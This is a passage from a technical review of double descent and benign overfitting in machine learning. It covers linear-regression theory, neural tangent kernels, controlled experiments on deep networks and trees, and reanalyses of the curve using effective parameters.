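Let j be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant. Excess risk means the error above that of the best linear prediction. The theorem assumes independent observations, Gaussian or similarly light-tailed noise, a target whose average is linear in the features, and features that are a rotated and rescaled set of independent components. If no such j exists, or if j exceeds a fixed fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise, for Gaussian noise, the excess risk is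 with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

c‖β‖²ω₁ max(√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n)) + c ln(1/δ) σ² (j/n + n/Rⱼ),

where c is another constant and δ is not exponentially small in n. The expected excess risk is also at least σ²(j/n + n/Rⱼ)/c, so the noise term is correct up to constants. Overfitting is benign when r₀/n, j/n and n/Rⱼ all shrink to zero.

A small r₀/n means the total variance of the features, divided by the variance of the strongest direction, is small compared with the number of observations. If it is not, the minimum-norm solution can lose much of the signal. A small j/n means there are few strong directions relative to n, each adding about σ²/n of ordinary estimation error. A small n/Rⱼ means the tail contains far more than n directions of similar, low variance.

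The tail is useful because it acts like a ridge penalty. XXᵀ is the sum of a part from the strong features and a part from the tail. When the tail has many directions of similar variance, its part is close to τI, where τ is the total variance of the tail and I is the identity matrix. The minimum-norm coefficients on the strong features then nearly equal the ridge coefficients with nλ = τ. The tail fits the remainder, which is mostly noise.

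Suppose n = 100, with one feature of variance 1 and 10,000 features of variance 0.0001, so that τ = 1. If the target depends only on the strong feature, apart from noise, that feature's coefficient shrinks by about 1 percent, and estimating it adds about 0.01σ² to the test error. The weak features fit noise with a total squared size of about 100σ², but on a new input their contributions mostly cancel, so they add only about 100σ²/10,000 = 0.01σ². In total, fitting the 100 noisy targets exactly adds roughly 0.02σ² to the test error.

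This holds only for inputs like those in the training data. If the weak features of a new input are ten times their usual size, their contribution to the squared error grows 100-fold, to about σ². Free-run simulation can produce such inputs.

Equal eigenvalues do not meet the conditions, because then r₀ = p and r₀/n exceeds 1 throughout the overparameterized range. The error can still fall from its peak, as in the numbers above, but the overfitting is not benign.

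The conditions are also hard to meet with a fixed set of infinitely many features. If the kth eigenvalue is k^(−α) (ln(k + 1))^(−β), overfitting is benign only for α = 1 and β > 1, when the eigenvalues decay barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. The conditions are easier to meet with a large but finite set of features. Bartlett and colleagues take eigenvalues that decay exponentially and add the same small amount of independent noise to every feature. Overfitting is then benign if the number of features grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small. Because the theorem doesn't specify b and c, it can be used to identify trends that lead to benign overfitting, but not to establish that overfitting is benign for a particular dataset.

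Engineers increasingly train networks with optimizers other than plain gradient descent, and these can favor other solutions. In some settings, for example, Adam reaches the exact fit with the smallest possible largest coefficient. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, proved that overfitting can be benign for this solution too, but under stricter conditions. With 100 observations and 10,000 weak features, their result requires each weak feature to have a variance far below 0.000001, compared with far below 0.01 for the minimum-norm solution. For the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, the excess risk can grow in proportion to ln n when each feature is a scaled random sign, although earlier work had proved that overfitting is benign for this fit with Gaussian features.

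### Soft preferences and compressibility

Wilson's case that double descent is not specific to neural networks rests on soft preferences for simple solutions. A flexible model can generalize well if training can reach a complex function but does so only when the data require it. His main example is a high-order polynomial with coefficients wₖ, trained with the penalty

Σ gᵏwₖ², with g > 1,

so that higher powers cost more. When the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial fits a straight line, and it can still fit pure noise exactly. He compared a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty, an unpenalized one and a 2nd-order one on three problems with varying amounts of data. The penalized polynomial was as good as or better than the others in every case.

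A long-standing bound makes the idea precise. Before seeing the data, assign every possible model a weight P, with the weights summing to at most 1. For errors between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

expected error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

The weight P can depend on how far a trained model can be compressed. If the model compresses to C bits, then ln(1/P) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C, and the number of parameters does not appear in the bound. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bytes has an expected error at most 0.24 above its training error. For a network that compresses to 100,000 bytes, the added term exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

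PAC-Bayes bounds refine this by considering a distribution of good solutions instead of one. If many nearby parameter settings predict equally well, the solution takes fewer bits to describe because the parameters don't have to be specified precisely. Wilson cites a bound of this kind for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With at least 95 percent probability, the network's error rate is at most 16.6 percent.

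Wilson argues that past the threshold, larger models have similar training error but compress better after training, so their bounds improve. One proposed reason is that flat regions, where small changes in the parameters barely affect the loss, take up a larger share of the parameter space in larger models. Wilson calls the full explanation an open question. The bound shows that a compressible network will generalize, but the second fall also depends on larger networks being more compressible after training, which the bound does not show.

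Wilson reproduced double descent with a linear model in which each feature is the target plus independent noise of variance 1, so a single feature predicts the target poorly but the average of many predicts it well. The covariance matrix of these features has one large eigenvalue and a flat tail, which is close to the ideal case in Bartlett and colleagues' analysis. The example is weak evidence about why neural networks show double descent, because few real problems provide an unlimited supply of noisy copies of the target.

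Wilson also uses "benign overfitting" more loosely, for any model that can fit pure noise but generalizes well on structured data. In one of his examples, a Gaussian process (a kernel method) fits CIFAR-10 exactly even after some of the labels are altered. Its accuracy remains reasonable but steadily worsens as more labels are altered. Under the stricter definition, accuracy would have to approach the best possible level despite the noise.

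### The neural tangent kernel approximation

The linear theory can apply to a neural network if training barely changes its weights. Near the starting weights θ₀, the output for an input z is approximately

f(z; θ) ≈ f(z; θ₀) + ∇f(z; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. The approximation evaluates this gradient only at θ₀, so fitting it is linear regression with one fixed random feature per weight. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, is the dot product of these gradients at two inputs.

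A network with two weights, f(z) = awz, shows when the linear approximation works. Suppose both weights start at 10 and training has to raise the slope aw from 100 to 101. Each weight moves by only 0.05, and the linear approximation accounts for 99.75 percent of the change in slope. If both weights start at 0.1 and the slope has to rise from 0.01 to 1.01, each moves by about 0.9, and the approximation accounts for only 18 percent. The gradient with respect to a, which is wz, serves as a feature in the approximation, and in the second case it grows tenfold during training. Researchers call the first case lazy training and the second feature learning.

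For very wide networks with suitable starting weights, the approximation is accurate, and it explains why gradient descent finds an exact fit even though the loss has a complicated shape. It also gives some reason to expect benign overfitting. Bartlett and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel can decay slowly and that the number of features is very large but finite. In contrast, the eigenvalues of smooth kernels such as the Gaussian decay almost exponentially.

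However, their theorem does not cover these networks, because gradient features are not a rotated set of independent components. Hastie and colleagues therefore assume universality, meaning that Gaussian features with the same covariance would give the same limiting risk. Researchers have confirmed this assumption in several cases, but it does not hold for every network and dataset. Hastie and colleagues also acknowledge that learning the features could significantly change how an exact fit behaves.

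### Networks that learn their features

There is still no complete theory of double descent in nonlinear deep networks, according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review from November. One attempt, *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026), attributes the second fall to consistent feature learning. It also reports an example of "double ascent", in which error rises a second time. The most detailed results are for two-layer networks.

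In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) studied a target that depends on one direction in the input, with added noise. In their main example, the network has more than three first-layer weights per training example. If the second-layer weights start large, training is lazy at first, and the network learns only the best linear approximation to the target. It then fits the noise without learning the relevant direction.

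If the second-layer weights start small, the hidden units turn toward the relevant direction early in training. Training and test error fall together, in the simplest case down to the noise level. Much later, after a time roughly proportional to the number of hidden units, the second-layer weights grow large and the network fits the noise. The hidden units lose their alignment with the relevant direction, and test error rises to the level of a kernel method with fixed features. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning".

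In this model, training to an exact fit is worse than stopping early, so the overfitting is not benign. Larger networks also start to overfit later, so at a fixed training time they would look better for a reason unrelated to the minimum norm. But the amount of data grows with the network in this comparison, so the result is not a model-wise double-descent curve. Most of these results come from approximate equations, which agree well with simulated networks on 200-dimensional inputs. The proofs cover only the early part of training, before overfitting begins.

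*The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) derives exact limits for networks whose hidden units square their inputs. Let W be the m × d weight matrix, with one row per hidden unit and one column per input. The network's output depends on W only through the d × d matrix S = WᵀW, up to scaling. The sum of the squared weights equals the sum of the eigenvalues of S, so the usual penalty on squared weights is a penalty on the sum of those eigenvalues.

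Ridge regression on the products of inputs would instead penalize the sum of the squared eigenvalues. The network's penalty is the same for eigenvalues of 1 and 0 as for 0.5 and 0.5, but the ridge penalty is twice as large for the first pair. Ridge therefore tends to spread the fit over many directions, while the network's penalty favors solutions that a few hidden units could represent. A linear theory with fixed features and an ordinary ridge penalty does not account for this preference.

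Once the width m is at least d, the limiting test error does not depend on m, provided the penalty is scaled to match. A plot of error against width would therefore be flat beyond m = d, even for networks with far more weights than training examples. As the penalty shrinks, a cusp appears in the plot of test error against the amount of data. It occurs at the interpolation threshold, the amount of data beyond which the network can no longer fit noisy targets exactly. That amount is proportional to d², not to the number of weights. Simulations agreed closely with the theory, which assumes Gaussian inputs and a target that the network can represent.

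## Controlled experiments on neural networks and other learners

The 2019 paper that named double descent, by Belkin and colleagues, relied mainly on experiments. They first used random Fourier features, which are waves of random frequency and direction computed from the input. They fitted increasing numbers of these features to 10,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, and chose the minimum-norm solution when there was more than one exact fit. Test error fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Past the peak, it dropped below its earlier minimum. A kernel method equivalent to using infinitely many features did better still. The curves were similar for small photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts.

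Least squares has an exact solution, so only the number of features changed from one fit to the next. Networks with all layers trained are harder to study, because a poor fit can come from the optimizer instead of a lack of parameters. Belkin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. With 784 pixels and ten outputs, a network with H hidden units has 795H + 10 parameters. The interpolation threshold and the peak in test error were both at about 40,000 parameters (about 50 hidden units), which is the number of images times the number of classes.

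Belkin and colleagues changed the training procedure at the threshold. Below it, each network started with the trained weights of the next smaller one and small random values for its additional units. This made training error fall steadily with size. Above the threshold, every network started from random weights. They also reduced the step size during training, but only below the threshold. The peak at the threshold could have been an artifact of these changes, so they repeated the MNIST experiment with random starting weights at every size. The results varied more and training error no longer fell steadily, but double descent was still visible.

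They also tested decision trees, which sort inputs into groups, called leaves, and predict one value for each. They first added leaves to a single tree until it fitted 10,000 MNIST images, then averaged increasing numbers of such trees. Test error peaked at the switch from adding leaves to adding trees, although researchers who later reanalysed the experiment dispute whether leaves and trees belong on the same axis. Boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors, gave a similar curve.

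### Deep networks of varying width

*Deep Double Descent* extended the experiments to commonly used architectures. In the best-known experiment, Nakkiran and colleagues trained ResNet18s, 18-layer image classifiers with shortcut connections between layers, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They gave 15 percent of the images a wrong label, chosen at random once before training. The networks' four groups of layers had k, 2k, 4k and 8k filters, and the researchers varied k to change the network's size. The standard network has k = 64. They trained every network for 4,000 epochs with the Adam optimizer. As k increased, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which training error approached zero, and fell again. They measured test error against equally noisy labels, so even a perfect classifier would have had an error of 15 percent.

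They also varied the width of a five-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, and the embedding dimension of six-layer transformers that translate between languages. The table gives their results for several combinations of data and network (SGD is stochastic gradient descent).

| Data | Network | Added label noise | Peak as size grows | Peak during training |
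|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, SGD | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, Adam | None | Yes | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, SGD | 10 or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10 to 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10 or 20% | Yes | Yes |
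| Translation | Transformer | None | Yes | No |

Without added label noise, the ResNet18 curve on CIFAR-10 had a plateau near the threshold instead of a peak. The peaks on CIFAR-100 show that added noise is not always necessary. They are weaker evidence that double descent can occur without any label noise, because the original CIFAR-100 labels contain errors. Stephenson and Lee avoided CIFAR-100 because its labels are much noisier and more ambiguous than those of CIFAR-10. The peak for the convolutional network trained with Adam on CIFAR-10 is therefore better evidence that double descent can occur with fairly clean labels.

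The translation experiments are the closest to forecasting because the transformer predicts each word from the source sentence and the correct preceding words, so its test loss is a one-step prediction error. Nakkiran and colleagues measured this loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct word. The training examples were also dependent, since each sentence supplied one example for every word. A peak in test loss can therefore occur without independent training examples, but these experiments don't establish that one occurs in free-run generation, where the model would use its own earlier words instead of the correct ones.

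### Effective model complexity

Several changes moved the peak without changing the number of parameters. Data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images, makes the training set harder to fit. It moved both the interpolation threshold and the peak toward wider networks. More label noise or more training examples did the same. Effective model complexity is meant to cover all these cases. In symbols, for a training procedure T, it is

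EMC(T) = max { n : E[training error of T on n samples] ≤ ε },

where the average is over training sets of size n. The definition covers the whole procedure, including architecture, optimizer and training time, and it depends on the true distribution of labels. Older measures, such as how well an architecture can fit random labels, ignore the training procedure and so cannot explain a peak that appears during training.

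Under the hypothesis, any change that raises EMC lowers test error if EMC is sufficiently far below or above the number of samples. In between, such a change may lower or raise test error. For random Fourier features, EMC is the number of features, and in a test on small images of clothing, the peak in test error followed that number as the amount of data changed.

The hypothesis makes definite predictions only away from the threshold. Near the threshold, test error could peak, level off or fall steadily without contradicting it. The prediction above the threshold also fails for some linear models, in which risk rises again as useless features are added. Nakkiran and colleagues stated the hypothesis only for neural networks on natural data, where their experiments supported it.

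### More data and higher test error

The same reasoning explains how more data can raise test loss. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes on 4,000 and on 18,000 sentence pairs from a German–English translation dataset. The larger set generally gave lower test loss, but fitting it took a larger model, so test loss peaked at a larger embedding dimension. A model of intermediate size could be well past the peak with 4,000 pairs but close to it with 18,000, and some of these models had higher test loss when trained on the larger set.

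When only the amount of training data varied, two transformers of different sizes each showed a range in which more examples raised the test loss. The effect was milder in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where four times as many images made no difference to test error over a range of widths. Nakkiran found the corresponding peak in linear regression, so the peak does not require learned features.

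In these experiments, more data never hurt if training stopped at the point of lowest test error, so the smaller dataset did better only when training ran for a long fixed time. Comparing only 4,000 and 18,000 pairs would also miss any rise and fall in test error between those sizes. Any forecasting study that tries only two record lengths has the same problem.

### Why test error can fall twice during training

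Nakkiran and colleagues attributed epoch-wise double descent to the same threshold. With 20 percent label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error of small ResNet18s fell throughout training. For networks just large enough to fit the data, it fell and then rose, and for larger ones it fell, rose and fell again. The pattern held for three optimizers and three step-size schedules, including a constant one. In some cases with 10 percent noise, the final error was below the first minimum, so stopping training at the first rise would have produced a worse network.

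Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proposed a different cause: parts of a model that learn at different speeds each produce their own U-shaped error curve, and two such curves can add up to a double descent. They worked this out for linear regression with independent features and many more observations than features. After t steps of gradient descent from zero, feature i contributes approximately

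Uᵢ(t) = sᵢ²θᵢ²(1 − ηsᵢ²)²ᵗ + (σ²/n)(1 − (1 − ηsᵢ²)ᵗ)²

to the risk above the noise level. Here sᵢ² is the variance of the feature, θᵢ is its true coefficient, η is the step size and σ² is the noise variance. As in the earlier formula for gradient descent, the first term is unlearned signal and the second is fitted noise.

Their example has a fast feature with s = 1 and θ = 1.5 and a slow one with s = 0.15 and θ = 10, both with η = 0.05. The two carry equal signal, because 1² × 1.5² and 0.15² × 10² are both 2.25. Setting σ²/n = 2 gives the following errors.

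| Steps | Fast feature | Slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 2.17 | 3.23 |
| 80 | 1.94 | 1.89 | 3.83 |
| 670 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 3.06 |
| No limit | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

By step 16 the model has learned about half of the fast feature and almost none of the slow one. It then overfits the fast feature, and the total error rises. By step 670 it has learned enough of the slow feature to bring the total error to its lowest value, after which it overfits that feature too. The model has only two coefficients and never comes close to fitting the data exactly, so double descent over training time does not require crossing an interpolation threshold.

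Whether the hump appears depends on the size of the noise. With σ²/n = 0.5, the total error falls without a hump until late in training, because overfitting the fast feature adds less error than learning the slow one removes. The final rise in the example, from 3.06 to 4.00, depends on noise in the slow feature. Stephenson and Lee's model assumes that noise affects only the fast directions. Under that assumption, the total in the example would end at 2.00 and would not rise again after the second descent.

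Raising the slow feature's step size from 0.05 to about 2.22 removes the double descent, because both features then learn at the same rate. The total error has a single minimum of 2.12 at about step 15, well below either minimum in the table.

Heckel and Yilmaz tried the same remedy on deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent label noise. In a five-layer convolutional network, the last layer learned faster than the earlier ones. Giving it a smaller step size eliminated the double descent and lowered the best test error during training. In a ResNet18, slowing the later half of the layers also eliminated the double descent. The convolutional network's variance rose throughout training, whereas in model-wise double descent variance typically rises and then falls as models grow. This is good evidence that epoch-wise and model-wise double descent can have different causes.

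Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, derived formulas for a linear model with two groups of features of different strength. If the model learns the weaker group extremely slowly, those features in practice never contribute, and the test error shows only ordinary overfitting. *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) found that a second layer can cause epoch-wise double descent in another way, which a one-layer analysis misses.

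Stephenson and Lee tested the idea by reducing the CIFAR-10 images to the 100 strongest patterns of variation across the training set, which account for 90 percent of the variance. The ResNet18 could still fit the training set, and its double descent disappeared, though test error was higher because the discarded patterns were informative. In a second experiment, they trained the network normally and then replaced the weights of its last layer with an approximation to the weights that unlimited training would give. This removed the double descent at every noise level they tried and, with noisy labels, also lowered test error.

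They call the second result a strict counterexample to the effective-model-complexity hypothesis, because the procedure passes the threshold without a peak. The result is evidence against the idea that crossing the threshold causes the peak. However, Nakkiran and colleagues claimed only that test error may rise near the threshold, so the absence of a peak does not contradict their hypothesis.

### Trading model size for training time

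If large networks learn faster than small ones, a plot of test error against size at a fixed training time partly reflects how far each network's training has progressed. Boopathy and Fiete (2024), in *Unified Neural Network Scaling Laws and Scale-time Equivalence*, proposed that size and training time are interchangeable. In their simplified model, the learned function depends on the number of adjustable parameters p and the training time t almost entirely through the product pt. They used this to explain model-wise double descent, arguing that at a given time a small network may have learned only the noisy features, which are learned quickly, while a larger one has also learned the informative features, which take longer.

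They tested the equivalence on three image datasets by measuring how long networks of different widths took to begin to generalize. This time was almost inversely proportional to the cube root of the parameter count, so a network with eight times as many parameters needed about half the training time. They give only a heuristic argument for using the cube root to measure size. They also predicted the error of larger networks on MNIST from small ones trained for up to 100 epochs, with small discrepancies.

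This only weakly supports a general explanation of the peak. The bound on the error of the equivalence grows exponentially with pt, so it is weakest late in training, when networks fit their data exactly. The trade-off also did not hold under Adam, where the training time needed first fell and then rose as models grew. Nakkiran and colleagues used Adam for their best-known ResNet18 curve, so the proportional trade-off doesn't directly explain that curve.

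### Label noise, early stopping and weight decay

Adding label noise makes the peak higher and moves it toward larger models. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports both effects and adds that a peak at the threshold does not always appear in deep learning. Nakkiran and colleagues regard added noise as a stand-in for any mismatch between the data and what the network can easily represent. For example, suppose the labels were altered by a deterministic rule too complex for the network to learn. An ideal classifier could undo the rule without losing accuracy, but the altered labels would be effectively random for the network, and Nakkiran and colleagues would expect the same double descent. This agrees with linear regression, where structure that the model cannot represent acts like noise.

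Stephenson and Lee measured how much noise it takes to produce epoch-wise double descent. They trained ResNet18s of several widths on CIFAR-10 with 0 to 10 percent noise, averaging over ten random seeds. Below 2.5 percent, they saw no double descent at any width. At the standard width, noise between 2.5 and 5 percent produced a second descent that ended below the first. At 10 percent, double descent was strong, but the first minimum was lower than the second. Stopping training when test error starts to rise therefore produces a worse network only in the middle range.

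Early stopping usually removes the model-wise peak too. When Nakkiran and colleagues evaluated each network at the point in training where its test error was lowest, many of their peaks disappeared. This fits their hypothesis, because such networks never reach zero training error. However, ResNet18s on CIFAR-100 without added noise still showed double descent. A practical rule would choose the stopping time using separate validation data instead of the test error, and could do somewhat worse.

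Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step and, for plain gradient descent, is equivalent to a ridge penalty. Pezeshki and colleagues related it to early stopping by showing that, in their linear model, training for t steps with step size η and penalty λ is approximately the same as training to completion with penalty λ + 1/(ηt). With η = 0.1, training to completion with a penalty of 0.01 therefore has about the same effect as stopping after 1,000 steps with no penalty.

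They then trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with 15 percent label noise and different amounts of weight decay, averaging over 50 seeds. With strong decay, test error fell without later overfitting. Intermediate decay gave a U-shaped curve, and weak decay gave double descent, as in the linear model. The agreement is only qualitative, since the linear model predicts squared error and the experiment measured misclassified images.

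Weight decay does not always remove the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues found that convolutional networks with a decay of 0.0005 still showed double descent. They also found double descent in test error when they fixed the size of a ResNet18 and varied the decay from 0 to 0.1.

### Repetitions in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have reproduced the pattern, mostly in similar settings. Wilson found it in ResNet18s of varying width on CIFAR-100. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) found no double descent in test error without label noise, but found it at 20 percent label noise and more strongly at 60 percent. Even without label noise, the networks' reliance on texture rather than shape rose and fell during training, so they can go through distinct phases of learning that are not visible in test error. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also found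 no epoch-wise double descent without label noise, and a stronger effect at 20 percent noise than at 10 percent.

These results support the original observations but limit their scope, since networks often show no peak on clean data. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that double descent is also generally absent from studies of how vision transformers, another kind of image classifier, improve with size.

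Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, repeated the convolutional experiment with 20 percent label noise and again with completely random labels. They measured cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the network gives to the test label. With random labels in ten classes, the best strategy is to give each class a probability of one tenth, which scores 2.303. At a width of 14, near the peak, ordinary networks averaged 8.659 because they assigned high probabilities to wrong labels. A count of misclassified images would not reveal this, so a peak can be large in one measure of test error and invisible in another.

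For comparison, Cheng and Spiegel departed from ordinary training in three ways: they added random noise to every step, mildly favored small weights, and averaged the predictions of the trained networks. This approximates an average over all plausible settings of the weights. The cross-entropy at the same width was also 2.303, and it showed no pronounced peak at either noise level.

A further experiment tested the effect of averaging alone. With 20 percent label noise, the test error of individual networks peaked, but when the predictions of 32 or more ordinary networks of each width were averaged, the error fell steadily as width increased. With random labels, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak in cross-entropy but did not remove it. The networks in each average were trained on the same images with the same wrong labels, and differed only in their starting weights and the order of the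 examples. Much of the peak at 20 percent noise therefore came from the randomness of training. In Adlam and Pennington's theory for random features, averaging over initializations likewise removes the divergence.

Cheng and Spiegel also repeated the random-forest experiment on MNIST. The forest's cross-entropy peaked near the point where a single tree fitted the data, then dropped sharply as they averaged more trees. The second descent in a forest therefore comes from averaging many trees, unlike in a wider network, which is still a single model.

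### Inferring causes from the experiments

In all these studies, the researchers changed the width, the labels, the amount of data or the training procedure, and then trained again. Such experiments can establish that changing one of these raises or lowers test error in a given setting. They also show that the model-wise peak does not occur at a fixed number of parameters, because it moves when the researchers make the same networks' training data easier or harder to fit.

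The cause of the peak is harder to establish. Widening a network simultaneously changes its capacity, the features it learns and how fast it trains. Adding label noise moves the threshold and increases the error that an exact fit produces. In linear regression, Schaeffer and colleagues could remove the small singular values without changing anything else, but researchers have no equally clean operation for a deep network. In their summary of the work, Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit the data and that noisy labels ruin that solution, but they leave the mechanism as an open question.

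The causal evidence is stronger for epoch-wise double descent, because Heckel and Yilmaz removed the pattern by changing only how fast the layers learned relative to each other. But a different step size can also lead training to a different final network, so the experiment doesn't prove that timing alone causes the pattern.

Most of the experiments also use small images, independent examples and wrong labels chosen at random. In a recorded time series, a faulty sensor may produce errors that persist for many steps. The label-noise threshold of 2.5 percent for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 therefore cannot be used to estimate how much measurement noise would produce a peak in test error for a learned model of a motor or a river.

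## Reanalyses of the curve, and the evidence from large language models

Most plots of double descent have the total number of parameters on the horizontal axis. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that in several well-known plots this total hides a switch between two ways of enlarging the model. Each way on its own gives an ordinary U-shaped curve or a steady fall in test error, and the second descent begins at the switch. They reanalyzed Belkin and colleagues' experiments on decision trees, boosting and random Fourier features, and left deep networks for later work.

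### Leaves and trees

The tree experiment is the easiest to separate into stages. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree, then averaged increasing numbers of full-grown trees. They had to switch because a tree cannot usefully have more leaves than there are training images. In practice, growth stops earlier because a leaf whose images all have the same label needs no further split. The averaged trees differ because each split considers a random selection of features.

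Curth and colleagues varied the numbers of leaves and trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U-shaped curve or leveled off as they allowed more leaves. With the number of leaves fixed, it fell and then flattened as they added trees. Joining the curve for adding leaves to a single tree to the curve for adding full-grown trees reproduces the published plot. When they switched from adding leaves to adding trees earlier, the peak moved to the new switching point, and a sufficiently early switch removed it.

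Boosting gave the same result. Belkin and colleagues had added boosting rounds until the training error was close to zero, and then averaged independent boosted models. Test error peaked only where they switched from adding rounds to averaging models.

### Minimum-norm regression as regression on components

In linear regression the experimenter only adds features, so a second way of adding parameters is harder to see. Curth and colleagues find one by comparing the minimum-norm solution with principal component regression. Principal components are the directions in which the features vary most, in order of variance. Principal component regression fits the target by least squares on the first k of these components.

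When there are more features than observations, the n observations determine at most n components. Christensen (2024) proves in *Double Descent* that regression on all of these components gives exactly the minimum-norm solution. For example, with 10,000 images and 15,000 random features, the fit has only 10,000 coefficients. The 5,000 excess features add no coefficients, but they change the components, which depend only on the inputs.

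Each added feature adds a component until the threshold, after which the number of components stays at n and only the number of excess features grows. Curth and colleagues varied the two numbers separately and found that test error followed a U-shaped curve as they kept more components, but fell as they added excess features. By alternating between the two, they produced several peaks. They also obtained a second descent with too few components for the model ever to fit its training data exactly.

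This argument is weaker than the one about trees, because averaging trees replaces one kind of model with another, whereas the pseudoinverse is the same formula on both sides of the threshold. Describing the fit in terms of two mechanisms is valid, but the experimenter did not switch between them. The description is also compatible with the singular-value account of the peak. Discarding the weakest components is one of the interventions that removed the spike for Schaeffer and colleagues, and Curth and colleagues found that excess features move the matrix of components further from singular.

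### Effective parameters

To put all these models on one axis, Curth and colleagues use the fact that each prediction is a weighted sum of the training targets,

f̂(x) = s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ.

Statisticians call such a method a smoother. For a set of m inputs, they define the effective number of parameters as

(n/m) Σ ‖s(x)‖²,

where the sum runs over the m inputs and ‖s(x)‖² is the sum of the squared weights for one of them. A method that averages the k nearest training examples has weights of 1/k and uses n/k effective parameters. For ordinary least squares below the threshold, the effective number on the training inputs equals the raw number p.

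The new step is to calculate the effective number separately for training inputs and new inputs. Suppose each leaf of a full-grown tree holds one of 10,000 training images. A single tree copies the label of one image, so the squared weights sum to 1 and the effective number is 10,000. If four trees match a new image to four different training images and their predictions are averaged, each weight is 1/4, the squares sum to 1/4, and the effective number falls to 2,500. For a training image, all four trees return its own label, so the effective number stays at 10,000.

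For the task of telling zeros from other digits, Curth and colleagues replotted test error against the effective number of parameters, measured on test inputs. All three double-descent curves folded back into U shapes, because the effective number of parameters stops rising at the original curve's peak and then falls.

The distinction also suggests why statisticians overlooked the second descent. They often measured in-sample error, which is the error on new noisy targets drawn at the training inputs. A model that fits its data exactly predicts the old target at each input, so its expected squared error is 2σ², the noise variance of the old target plus that of the new one. Every exact fit has this error, however large the model, so in-sample error cannot show a second descent.

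The U shape is partly built into the measure. For fixed weights and noise of variance σ², the variance of a prediction is σ²‖s(x)‖². The effective number on test inputs is therefore the average variance multiplied by n/σ², and it must peak wherever the variance does. (For trees this is only approximate, because the training labels influence the splits and hence the weights.)

The effective number does not determine the error by itself either. The table shows it for the earlier example of 100 observations, with features that enter in order of usefulness.

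| Features p | Effective parameters on new inputs | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 0.087 |
| 66 | 200 | 0.15 |
| 90 | 1,000 | 0.51 |
| 110 | 1,111 | 0.64 |
| 151 | 200 | 0.47 |
| 1000 | 11 | 0.94 |

The models with 66 and 151 features both use 200 effective parameters, but the larger one has three times the risk because it loses a third of the signal. In Curth and colleagues' data, excess features lowered the error for a given number of components. When extra features are nearly useless, as here, the two halves of the curve do not match closely when plotted against effective parameters.

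### Effective parameters in neural networks

A neural network is not obviously a smoother. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, turn it into one by following its training step by step. If step t changes the weights by Δθₜ, the trained network's prediction is approximately

f₀(x) + Σ ∇fₜ₋₁(x)·Δθₜ,

where f₀ is the untrained network and ∇fₜ₋₁ is the gradient just before the step. The neural tangent kernel approximation uses only the gradient at the start, while this one updates it at every step. For a small network on MNIST, that reduced the approximation error by orders of magnitude.

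With squared error, gradient descent moves the network's weights in proportion to the differences between the targets and the current predictions, so each term in the sum is linear in the training targets. Substituting each step into the next gives the final prediction as a weighted sum of the targets plus an offset from the untrained network. The coefficients on the targets give an effective number of parameters.

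Jeffares and colleagues repeated an experiment by Belkin and colleagues in which networks with one hidden layer learn to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Test error showed double descent as the networks widened. The effective number of parameters kept rising on training inputs, but on test inputs it fell once the networks passed the interpolation threshold. Beyond that threshold, wider networks therefore smoothed more over the training labels when predicting the labels of new images, even though they had more weights.

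This is the best evidence that the reanalysis extends beyond linear models and trees, but it covers only small networks with a single output and squared error. The calculation needs a gradient for every training and test example at every step, which is probably too expensive for very large networks. But it doesn't need test labels, so a researcher could compare the two effective numbers before measuring any test error. Jeffares and colleagues also found that the two numbers diverge in grokking, where a network begins to generalize long after it has fitted its training data.

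### The dispute over random forests

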